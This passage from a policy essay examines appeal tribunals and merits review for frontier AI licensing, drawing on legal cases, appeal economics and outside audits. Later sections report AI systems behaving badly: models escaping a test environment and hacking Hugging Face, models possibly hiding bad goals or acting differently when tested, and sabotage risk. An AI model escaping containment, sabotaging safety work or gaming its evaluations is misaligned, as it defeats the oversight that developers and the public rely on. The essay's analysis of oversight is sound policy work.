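A separate panel could decide quickly what happens until the full ruling. British construction law has a similar system, in which an adjudicator normally decides a dispute within 28 days and the parties must comply until a court or arbitrator settles it. For AI, a small panel with a technical member could rule on stays within a week. Wiseway got an order from a judge the same day, which suggests that a ruling could take less than a week, although that order only preserved the existing position.

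The panel could combine a stay with an early hearing, as the Australian tribunal did in a 2025 disability case that Moray & Agnew describe. The tribunal suspended an order to fund an exercise device because the government could not have recovered the money, and it brought the hearing forward because the delay might harm the participant's health.

Conditional release makes the appeal less urgent and can produce useful evidence, as supervised work did for Shi, the migration agent. A developer could serve a limited group of customers while the regulator watched for misuse. However, a few months without incident would not prove much about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

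The Regulatory Policy Institute found that the short deadline for lodging Australian energy appeals favoured the network companies, which had the staff to prepare a complicated case quickly. Short deadlines for AI appeals could favour developers in the same way. A developer will often have its test results and experts ready on the day of a refusal, while a charity that opposes a release may still be looking for an expert.

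Wiseway's case also shows that an urgent decision can be flawed. During the stay proceedings, the government withdrew 81 alleged breaches of the security rules. The tribunal gave its reasons eight days after the hearing, and the Federal Court later found that they included an argument the company had never made. The court still upheld the refusal, partly because it allowed for the urgency.

Mistakes like these are easier to accept in a stay, because the tribunal can change it when better evidence arrives. Before the final ruling on a disputed safety test, the regulator and any outside group in the case need enough time to rerun the test. If that takes three months, a one-month deadline would leave the tribunal relying on whatever results the developer had already prepared.

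## Whether reviewers know enough to overrule a regulator

A tribunal that re-decides a safety case has to understand what the tests show and what the statute requires, and judge how much risk the public should accept. Few people are good at all three. The invented licensing case raises the technical question of whether nine break-ins on 40 simulated networks mean that the model could break into real companies, and the legal question of what the statute means by a "serious risk". Whether the country should tolerate that risk for the sake of better software is a matter of judgement, on which engineers have no special authority.

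### What the developer, the regulator and the tribunal each know

The developer knows the most about its model because it trained the model and has all the test logs. But it is a poor judge of acceptable risk, since it keeps the revenue while other people bear most of the harm. The regulator knows less about any one model but sees models from several companies, so it may notice when a result is odd.

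Outside testers also find things that developers miss. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute discovered.

| Knowledge | Developer | Regulator | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a test shows | Most, for its own model | Some, across several developers | Little, unless it has technical members |
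| What the statute means | Its lawyers' reading | Experience of applying it | Most |
| How much risk is acceptable | Has money at stake | Has a mandate from the legislature | No special expertise, but no stake either |

A tribunal should be more willing to overrule a regulator on some questions than on others. It has no reason to defer to the regulator about what "serious" means. But before it overrules the regulator's engineers on how well a simulated network predicts a real attack, it should ask why it is more likely to be right than they are. The Bunnings tribunal rarely faced this kind of technical disagreement.

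### How many experts the regulators have

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, according to the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. A few days later the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if all 38 became evaluators, the total would be less than half of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, a figure cited in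 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The American testing centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its work as based on voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer reports that the centre has about $15 million in funding this year, and that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Neither body can order a developer to do anything. In an appeal, they would be expert witnesses or advisers rather than the regulator whose decision was under review.

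Pay explains part of the shortage of experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A tribunal would find it even harder to recruit them, because it might hear only a few AI cases a year and could not offer a full-time job.

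The tribunal's position also looks less hopeless given these numbers. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators may be able to assign three or four to any one model. A tribunal with two good technical members and a laboratory to rerun the main test would know nearly as much about that model as the regulator, although both would know far less than the developer.

### How a less accurate tribunal can still reduce errors

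A tribunal can be useful without knowing more than the regulator, provided that the people who appeal are mainly those who received wrong decisions. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that the losing side often knows whether a decision was a mistake. Letting that side choose whether to appeal uses its knowledge and saves money, because the tribunal hears only some cases. Since the losing side has this knowledge, it makes sense to let it start appeals instead of having the tribunal pick cases itself.

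Suppose a regulator refuses permission for 100 models, and 20 of those refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 90% of the wrongly refused developers but only 20% of the rightly refused ones, because the latter expect to lose. The tribunal decides 70% of its cases correctly, whether the refusal was right or wrong.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 80 |
| Developer appeals | 18 | 16 |
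| Tribunal overturns the refusal | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Errors at the end | 7.4 | 4.8 |

The tribunal corrects 12.6 mistakes and makes 4.8 new ones, so errors fall from 20 to about 12, even though the tribunal is right only 70% of the time and the regulator's refusals were right 80% of the time. If the tribunal had re-decided all 100 cases, there would have been 30 errors.

The result depends on rightly refused developers not appealing. Each additional percentage point of these developers who appeal adds 0.24 errors, so the benefit disappears once about 53% of them appeal. If they all appeal, errors rise to about 31.

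Shavell's own model was kinder to appeals than this example. As Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, point out, he assumed that the appeal court can verify errors more precisely than the trial court. The example shows that this assumption isn't essential, but it makes several others:

- Developers know whether their refusal was a mistake. An overconfident company may sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe, and will appeal.
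- The tribunal's mistakes are independent of the regulator's. If a shared test meant that the tribunal recognised only 40% of the wrong refusals, errors would fall only to 17.6.
- Both kinds of error are equally bad. Here the tribunal releases about 2.6 safe models for each unsafe one, which may be too few.
- The regulator decides in the same way whether or not anyone can appeal.

Wrong approvals, which developers never appeal against, do not appear in the example at all.

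### Whether the right developers would appeal

Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gives the exact condition for appeals to sort good cases from bad. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be what an appeal is worth on average to a party that has suffered an error, *R*<sub>n</sub> what it is worth to one that hasn't, and *c* what it costs. If

*R*<sub>c</sub> > *c* > *R*<sub>n</sub>

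then only wronged parties appeal. If the cost is so low that everybody appeals, the state can add a fee to bring it between the two values. If the cost is so high that nobody appeals, a subsidy does the same job.

Relying on the cost of an appeal to deter weak ones works badly for frontier AI because the stakes vary so much. Suppose an appeal costs $10 million and has a 70% chance of succeeding if the developer was wronged and a 30% chance if it wasn't. For a small developer whose release is worth $20 million, an appeal is worth $14 million if it was wronged and $6 million if it wasn't, so it appeals only if it was wronged. For a developer whose release is worth $500 million, the figures are $350 million and $150 million, so it appeals either way. Only an additional fee of between $140 million and $340 million would deter the large developer's weak appeals but not its strong ones, and a fee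 of that size would stop the small developer from appealing at all.

A legislature could scale the fee to the value of the release, but somebody would have to estimate that value. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, accepts that fees are substantially harder to use in practice, partly because legal authorities lack the information to set them. The theory also depends on companies appealing mainly when a decision is probably wrong. Australian energy networks appealed against almost every major price decision, which suggests that rich companies do not behave this way.

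In a comment on the 1995 article, Edward Schwartz asked why the appeal court should not learn something from the fact that a party has appealed. In the example, 18 of the 34 appeals come from wrongly refused developers. A tribunal that knew only this would make slightly fewer errors by overturning every refusal appealed (18) than by upholding every one (20). But the rightly refused developers would soon notice that every appeal succeeded. If all 100 refused developers appealed, the tribunal would release 80 unsafe models. Shavell had already given this reason for judges to ignore the mere fact of an appeal, and it seems decisive.

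### What giving weight to the regulator's view changes

A tribunal can reconsider the whole decision and still treat the regulator's opinion as evidence. For example, if it overturned a refusal only when it was clearly convinced that the refusal was wrong, it might overturn 50% of the wrong refusals that reach it instead of 70%, but only 10% of the right ones instead of 30%.

| Rightly refused developers who appeal | Errors if the tribunal ignores the regulator's view | Errors if it gives that view weight |
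|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 19.4 | 15 |
| 100% | 31.4 | 19 |

Deference makes almost no difference to the total when few weak appeals arrive, but it turns a harmful system into a slightly useful one when every refused developer appeals. It also raises the number of safe models released for each unsafe one from 2.6 to 5.6. A tribunal without much technical knowledge should therefore give significant weight to the regulator's technical findings in decisions about dangerous models, where the appellants are rich and wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly refusing one.

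How much a reviewer should defer to a regulator depends on how the regulator reached its view. Careful testing by people who know the field deserves more weight than a guess, but a finding by ten engineers who all copied one flawed method deserves little more than a finding by one. The Regulatory Policy Institute argues against deferring too much because a regulator has a monopoly over its decisions and can keep the same blind spots for years without anybody forcing it to notice them. The Institute wants an independent second pair of eyes that is "expert enough" and has the resources to look properly, and a reviewer that always defers can't provide that.

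Appeal bodies seem to defer a good deal in practice. Shavell's 2010 paper reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. A court with the accuracy in the first example would overturn 30% of decisions even if all of them were correct, so American appeal courts must be either more accurate or more reluctant to interfere. The economics consultancy Oxera (2013) cites British government figures on 53 appeals against economic regulators and competition authorities between 2008 and 2012. Seven overturned the decision, 28 failed, and the other 18 had mixed results or were still running.

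### Why the EU requires expert boards to review fully

EU law is the most developed on what an expert reviewer owes appellants. The leading case concerned Aquind, a British company that wanted to lay an electricity cable between Britain and France. In 2017 it asked for an exemption from the EU's rules on such cables. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the request went to the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER), which refused it in June 2018 because it did not accept that the project was too risky to go ahead without one.

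Aquind appealed to ACER's Board of Appeal, whose members have senior experience in energy regulation or related fields. The board dismissed the appeal two months later. It held that it could check ACER's technical or complex assessments only for manifest errors, which is roughly how a court would have reviewed them.

In *Aquind Ltd v European Union Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2020), the EU General Court annulled a decision of the agency's Board of Appeal because the board had checked the agency's technical assessment only for manifest errors. Courts limit their review of complex technical assessments because judges are not technical experts. The General Court held that this reason did not apply to the board, since the legislature had put experts on it and given it all the agency's powers. If the board also limited its review, the court would be conducting a limited review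 of a limited review, and no independent body would ever examine the technical case in full. The Court of Justice upheld this reasoning in March 2023.

Aquind gained little from the victory because Britain had left the EU by the time the board reopened the case. The board held in June 2021 that the exemption rules no longer applied to the cable, so it never carried out the full review. Aquind later claimed compensation, including lost profits of up to about £226 million a year, but the EU General Court rejected the claim in *Aquind Ltd v European Union Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2025). Aquind appealed in August 2025, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER's interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025).

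The AI Act creates no board of appeal, so a provider that disputes a systemic-risk designation cannot rely on *Aquind*. The gap in review that worried the judges in that case remains for such providers, because the only independent reviewer, the General Court, has no technical members and expects to defer on complex assessments.

An expert board doesn't guarantee a correct result either, since both engineers and lawyers can make mistakes outside their own field. In September 2024 the General Court annulled another decision by ACER's board, which had approved a method for sharing the cost of electricity grid congestion between countries. Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs* presents the judgment as one about interpreting EU rules.

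### The chemicals board

The Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency is probably the closest existing model for an AI tribunal. Companies that sell chemicals in the EU have to supply safety data, and the agency can demand more tests if it finds the data inadequate. A company that thinks a test is pointless can appeal to the board.

A chair, a legally qualified member and a technically qualified member hear each case. They may not do any other work for the agency. The agency's management board appoints them from candidates the European Commission proposes, for a five-year term that it can renew once.

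The technical member matters because many of these appeals are about science. In a 2013 case, Honeywell objected to a demand that it test one of its refrigerants on rabbits in a 90-day inhalation study. The board annulled the demand because the agency had not properly justified that test. A court looking for a manifest error might easily have upheld the demand, since toxicologists do test chemicals on rabbits.

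Germany later argued that the board was not entitled to re-examine the scientific content of an evaluation. The General Court disagreed in *Germany v ECHA* (2019). In a parallel case decided the same day, *BASF Grillo-Werke Zinkoxid v ECHA*, it held that the board should look beyond manifest errors but need not redo the evaluation from scratch. The board asks whether the appellant's arguments show that the agency's decision was wrong.

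This standard suits a small panel with limited time because members examine the disputed science in depth and leave the rest alone. It also has the weakness that the energy networks exploited, but the technical member of an AI board could reduce this by spot-checking some undisputed results.

### How well generalist judges handle technical cases

Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 US state trial judges about the Supreme Court's criteria for admitting scientific evidence. Most judges supported the criteria, but only 4% clearly understood what an error rate is. This is discouraging because an AI safety case can depend on an error rate. However, the judges were interviewed without the expert witnesses who would explain the term in a real case.

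In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) compared how often the losing side appealed in American competition cases from federal trial courts and administrative judges between 1996 and 2006. Parties were significantly more likely to appeal when the case involved complex economic evidence, and significantly less likely to when the judge had taken basic training in economics. Baye and Wright concluded that some of these cases are too complicated for generalist judges.

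An appeal doesn't always mean the judge made a mistake. Complicated cases often involve more money, and uncertain evidence gives the losing party more to argue about. Judges who choose to study economics may already have been better at such cases. Still, the finding about training suggests that a tribunal could improve its decisions at low cost by teaching its members the basics of AI testing.

Patent law provides a more direct measure. Moore (2001) found that the specialist appeal court thought American trial judges had misinterpreted the patent in 33% of the cases that reached it. David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) found no evidence that experienced judges had fewer of their interpretations reversed. Either patents are too varied for experience to help, or the appeal court was unpredictable, in which case some of the 33% were not mistakes.

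During the Supreme Court's private discussion of the *Chevron* case, which involved a technical dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the remark to illustrate that governments need experts to regulate complicated technology, but the courts and legislatures that oversee those experts cannot easily follow their work. Since *Loper Bright*, judges can no longer defer to an agency merely because they find a statute confusing, but they can still defer to its judgment on facts they don't understand.

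Caputo thinks AI could help overseers query large technical records themselves. It could certainly help a tribunal find the one relevant log file among 50,000. But a tribunal should not rely on a model made by one of the parties, which limits its choice because there are few leading developers.

None of these studies compares a generalist tribunal with the regulator it reviews. They are evidence that judges make mistakes in technical cases and that training may reduce those mistakes. But the calculation above depends on who appeals and whether the tribunal's mistakes differ from the regulator's, and nobody has measured either for AI.

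### Canada's argument about a second layer

Canada's Bill C-27, which the government introduced in 2022, would have let the Privacy Commissioner recommend fines and order companies to change their practices. A new specialist tribunal, the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, would have decided whether to impose the fines and heard appeals against the Commissioner's findings and orders. The bill, which also contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

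The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, feared that the tribunal would add delay and cost. A company that lost before him could go to the tribunal and then to the courts, so a complainant might wait through three sets of proceedings. He suggested letting his office impose fines, subject to court review. If Parliament kept the tribunal, he wanted challenges to its decisions to go directly to the Federal Court of Appeal, which would remove one layer of review.

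His objection was stronger because the tribunal would not really have reviewed the merits. It could have substituted its own view on questions of law, but on questions of fact it could have intervened only for a "palpable and overriding error", the standard that Canadian appeal courts apply to trial judges. It would have had three to six members, at least three with experience in information and privacy law. Parliament would therefore have paid for a new body that was guaranteed expertise only in law, which the courts already had, and that would mostly have accepted the Commissioner's view of the technology.

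Some witnesses wanted to improve the tribunal instead of abolishing it. The law professor Ignacio Cofone was worried about the proposed AI commissioner, who would have been an official in a government department. He told a parliamentary committee that the best solution was to make the commissioner independent (openparliament.ca, 2024). His second choice was to move some of the commissioner's powers to the tribunal and appoint a higher proportion of experts to it.

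Until 2012, Britain referred the Civil Aviation Authority's reviews of airport prices to the Competition Commission whether or not anybody objected. According to Oxera, critics complained that this duplicated the work and in effect made a generalist body the real regulator of airports. Automatic referral also gave no indication of whether the original decision was wrong, which is the information Shavell's argument relies on appeals to provide. The Civil Aviation Act 2012 replaced it with a right of appeal on specific issues.

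The case against a second layer of review is strongest when the new body knows nothing the regulator doesn't, or when every decision goes to it. An AI tribunal with technical members and the power to make its own findings of fact would avoid the first problem. The second would depend on how many developers appealed.

### Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them

Reviewers' knowledge is of little use if they depend on one of the parties, as the American testing centre shows. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, which led Senator Budd's office (2026) to release a letter questioning officials about it. By November the centre's staff answered to the White House and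 it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A tribunal reviewing a White House decision would not get a neutral opinion from the centre.

A new American tribunal might have the same weakness. In *Trump v Slaughter* (2026), as Caputo explains, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Members who only decide appeals might still qualify for protection on other grounds, but Congress could not count on it. Federal judges have life tenure, which makes courts more attractive in the United States than their technical knowledge alone would justify.

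Experts from industry have different conflicts of interest. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and many own its shares. Excluding all of them would leave a tribunal with few candidates. A more practical rule would require members to sell their shares, publish their interests, and stay out of cases about former employers and those employers' rivals for a few years. EU boards could also stop letting an agency's own management appoint the people who review its decisions.

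In the 2013 *Response of the Queen's Bench Division to the Consultation*, English judges praised the Competition Appeal Tribunal for combining a senior lawyer or judge in the chair with members who know business, economics or accountancy. They wanted to keep panels of three for most cases, and opposed limiting chairs to eight years because that would waste the chairs' experience.

It would make sense for an AI review panel to keep its chairs for a long time and replace its technical members every two or three years. A chair's knowledge of procedure improves with time, but a technical member who left an AI lab eight years ago might never have worked with a modern AI agent.

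Panels also improve accuracy if their members think independently. If each of three members is right 70% of the time, a majority is right about 78% of the time, and errors in the first example fall from 12 to about nine. The real gain would be smaller because all three members hear the same witnesses. If the two lawyers simply followed the one engineer, there would be no gain, because the panel would be only as accurate as the engineer.

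### What review does to the regulator's own decisions

The possibility of an appeal can change a decision even if nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an official who wants to depart from the best decision but knows that a party will appeal if the departure costs that party more than an appeal would. Suppose the right fine is $100 million and an appeal costs each side $10 million. An official who wants to impose $150 million will settle for $110 million, because the fined party would appeal anything higher and the tribunal would cut the fine to $100 million.

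The threat of appeal works in both directions only if both sides can appeal. If a consumer group with as much at stake as the company could appeal, an official who favoured a $60 million fine would have to raise it to $90 million. If only the company can appeal, the official can safely impose $60 million. Similarly, an AI regulator that fears appeals from developers but not from the public has a reason to resolve its doubts in favour of release.

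Shavell also assumes that the tribunal will find the right answer. If it might not, the regulator will aim for the decision it expects the tribunal to reach. A tribunal with little technical knowledge might easily follow a count of break-ins but struggle with subtle evidence that an AI model behaves differently during tests. The regulator would then have a reason to base its refusals on break-ins, even when the subtle evidence was more worrying.

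Whether review makes officials more careful depends on what they care about. Chopard and colleagues model a decision-maker in a criminal trial who dislikes errors for the harm they do and also dislikes being reversed. Without appeals, an error costs the decision-maker an amount *H* in concern about that harm. With appeals that correct a share *q* of errors, and an embarrassment *z* at each reversal, the cost of an error becomes

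(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *z*

Suppose an official's loss from an uncorrected error, *H*, is 10, and the tribunal corrects 70% of errors. If reversal is very embarrassing, with *z* at 20, the expected loss from an error is 17, so the official takes more care than without review. If *z* is only 4, the expected loss is 5.8, and the official takes less care because the tribunal will probably fix the error. (The full model also includes the effect of errors on crime.) Reversal is more likely to be embarrassing enough to make officials more careful if the regulator publishes its reversal rate and its leaders have to explain it to the legislature.

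Practitioners tend to believe that the prospect of review makes regulators more careful. The Queen's Bench Division called a rigorous tribunal "a powerful incentive" to make decisions that will withstand review. Oxera agrees that the threat of appeal encourages regulators to get things right first time, but says they may also simplify decisions to make them appeal-proof, losing some accuracy. It adds that simple decisions can be useful precedents. An AI developer might well prefer a crude limit it can plan around to a subtle test it can't predict.

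Defensive caution can also take the form of paperwork. Caputo gives the example of a recent American air quality standard. To change one number, the Environmental Protection Agency spent three years, dealt with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". American courts review how an agency reasoned, so they can strike down a good rule because the agency didn't answer one comment. A merits tribunal has less reason to overturn a decision over such a gap, because it can supply the missing reasons itself. In this respect, merits review might lead regulators to write less defensively than judicial review does.

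Merits review still takes up the regulator's time. By Oxera's figures, appeals cost British regulators £3.4 million a year, less than 1% of the combined budgets of five of the largest. The burden would be greater for a small AI regulator. If each appeal occupied three of the EU's 36 evaluators for six months, ten appeals a year would use about 42% of the unit's working time, leaving less for testing new models. A regulator short of staff might start approving doubtful models to avoid appeals. A legislature that creates a right of appeal should therefore give the regulator a separate budget to defend its decisions.

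## Re-deciding a developer's own safety assessment

In the second version of the invented case, the hospital has no decision to appeal, because the developer released its model under its own limit of ten break-ins and not under a statute. Lawmakers could give the hospital a decision to appeal by having a regulator rule on the developer's safety finding, or they could have a licensed outside body judge the finding. Some developers already invite outside reviewers, and a court can sometimes hold a developer to promises it has published. Only a regulator's ruling leads directly to merits review, but the other methods could supply much of the evidence a tribunal would need.

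### Making a regulator rule on the assessment

The EU AI Act already relies heavily on self-assessment. It lists sensitive uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that normally make a system high-risk. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to a national authority on request. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for these uses to December 2027 but kept the self-assessment.

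Article 80 lets an authority overrule the provider. If the authority has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply.

The Act gives the right to contest a self-assessment mainly to the company that wrote it. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into folders, and classifies this as a narrow procedural task in its self-assessment. A rejected applicant who suspects that recruiters only open the first folder can complain to the authority. If the authority sides with the applicant, the company can go to court immediately. But if the authority reads the company's reasons and does nothing, the applicant usually has no decision to appeal.

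Providers of the largest models also make their own safety assessments. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own risk tiers, tests each model against them, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider normally needs an independent evaluation too, unless it cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

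The AI Office does not have to approve this report. It can ask questions and run its own tests, and the Commission can eventually order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. But if the Office is satisfied, it can simply file the report, and the judgment that the risk is acceptable remains the provider's.

A legislature could close this gap by making the regulator accept or reject each report, with reasons, within a fixed period such as 60 days. It would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If silence counts as acceptance, an understaffed office will approve some models without reading their reports, although outsiders will at least have an approval to challenge. If silence counts as rejection, the same office will block safe models. Treating silence as rejection would be sensible only for models that have crossed a danger threshold in testing,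 since there should be fewer of them and mistakes about them do more harm.

The statute also needs its own test of acceptable risk. Otherwise the developer's limit of ten break-ins would still decide the case.

### Using a licensed outside body

American lawmakers have mostly preferred auditors to approval by a regulator. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers, probably about five companies, to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess them continuously. Other large developers would need an annual independent audit. Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

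Verification organisations would see far more than the public does, but would not decide whether a developer may release a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the government, which could then decide whether to use its blocking powers. The organisation's opinion, like the developer's, is that of a private body, so a tribunal could not review it without a further provision. A simple provision would require the regulator to respond to each adverse finding with a reasoned decision that the developer and affected outsiders could appeal.

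*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would give the private body's opinion more legal weight. Developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

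A certificate like this would suit merits review much better than an ordinary audit opinion, because it changes other people's rights. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer, so it would have an interest in whether the developer deserved the certificate. A developer that failed to get one would need an appeal less, because it could apply to a competing body or stay outside the scheme. Licensing appeals usually belong to the applicant, but here it would do more good to give a right of appeal to the people who lose the right to sue.

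A tribunal would also need to know how much a certificate proves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest describes the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines the company as a whole. Nobody can yet deliver the two highest levels, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

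No audit available today can rule out serious deception. A tribunal couldn't either, but it could summon the engineers who ran the tests and question them under threat of prosecution, which private auditors cannot do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews published so far are voluntary. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in 2025 and reviewed two more of Anthropic's assessments in the spring of 2026.

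The first of the 2026 reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the risk that the model's own harmful actions would contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages hidden from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR graded each major claim on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

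METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all the steps towards it. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain, because it expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR also thought Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was weak, since much of it came from a survey of 16 employees.

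The survey asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. These five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this. Anthropic did not ask employees whose answers suggested low risk to clarify them.

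The survey mattered even more in the second case, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research, and the survey was its main evidence. The most reassuring answer an employee could give was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%, the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring, although their actual estimates would have been alarming.

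METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Both reviews led to changes. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. In the original version of the second review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as negative. METR left this out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake, but it also published the original so readers can see the criticism.

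Anthropic's contract with METR allowed Anthropic to veto publication of either review. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction changed the wording of one minor point. METR could say publicly that it was doing the reviews, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future contracts to let the developer make redactions but not veto publication. A tribunal could not accept even that arrangement, because a party cannot control what the tribunal publishes.

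Outside review also covers only what the reviewer looks at. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons requests had not run for eleven months on conversations through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. METR's spring reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research, so it had no particular reason to discover the problem. A reviewer who only reads a developer's argument will not learn that a filter is off. Somebody has to send a forbidden request through each route to the model and see whether the filter blocks it.

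### Enforcing what the developer promised

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still choose what to promise, but breaking the promise is now illegal.

The first public test came within weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

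OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

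The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no enforcement action over the complaint had become public by early December. A regulator's silence leaves the complainant, like the job applicant in the EU example, with no decision to appeal.

California did sue OpenAI in November, but over a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a *Politico* report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is relying instead on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community.

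California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

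The nuisance claim comes close to merits review. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, so a judge may have to weigh the two and decide whether OpenAI should change how it works. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. That amount is trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change its testing would matter far more.

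LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. Such lawsuits don't need a regulator, but the plaintiffs have to prove their case, usually without having seen the developer's test results beforehand.

### How an audit differs from merits review

An auditor checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claims and whether the developer followed the relevant rules. A merits reviewer decides whether the developer should release the model and on what terms, and could reject a release after a favourable audit or allow one after an unfavourable audit.

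| Situation | Likely audit result | Possible result on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer honestly reports nine break-ins, and its own limit is ten | Passes | Refuse, or allow only vetted customers |
| The developer's evidence is weak, but outside tests and months of safe use are reassuring | Fails | Allow |
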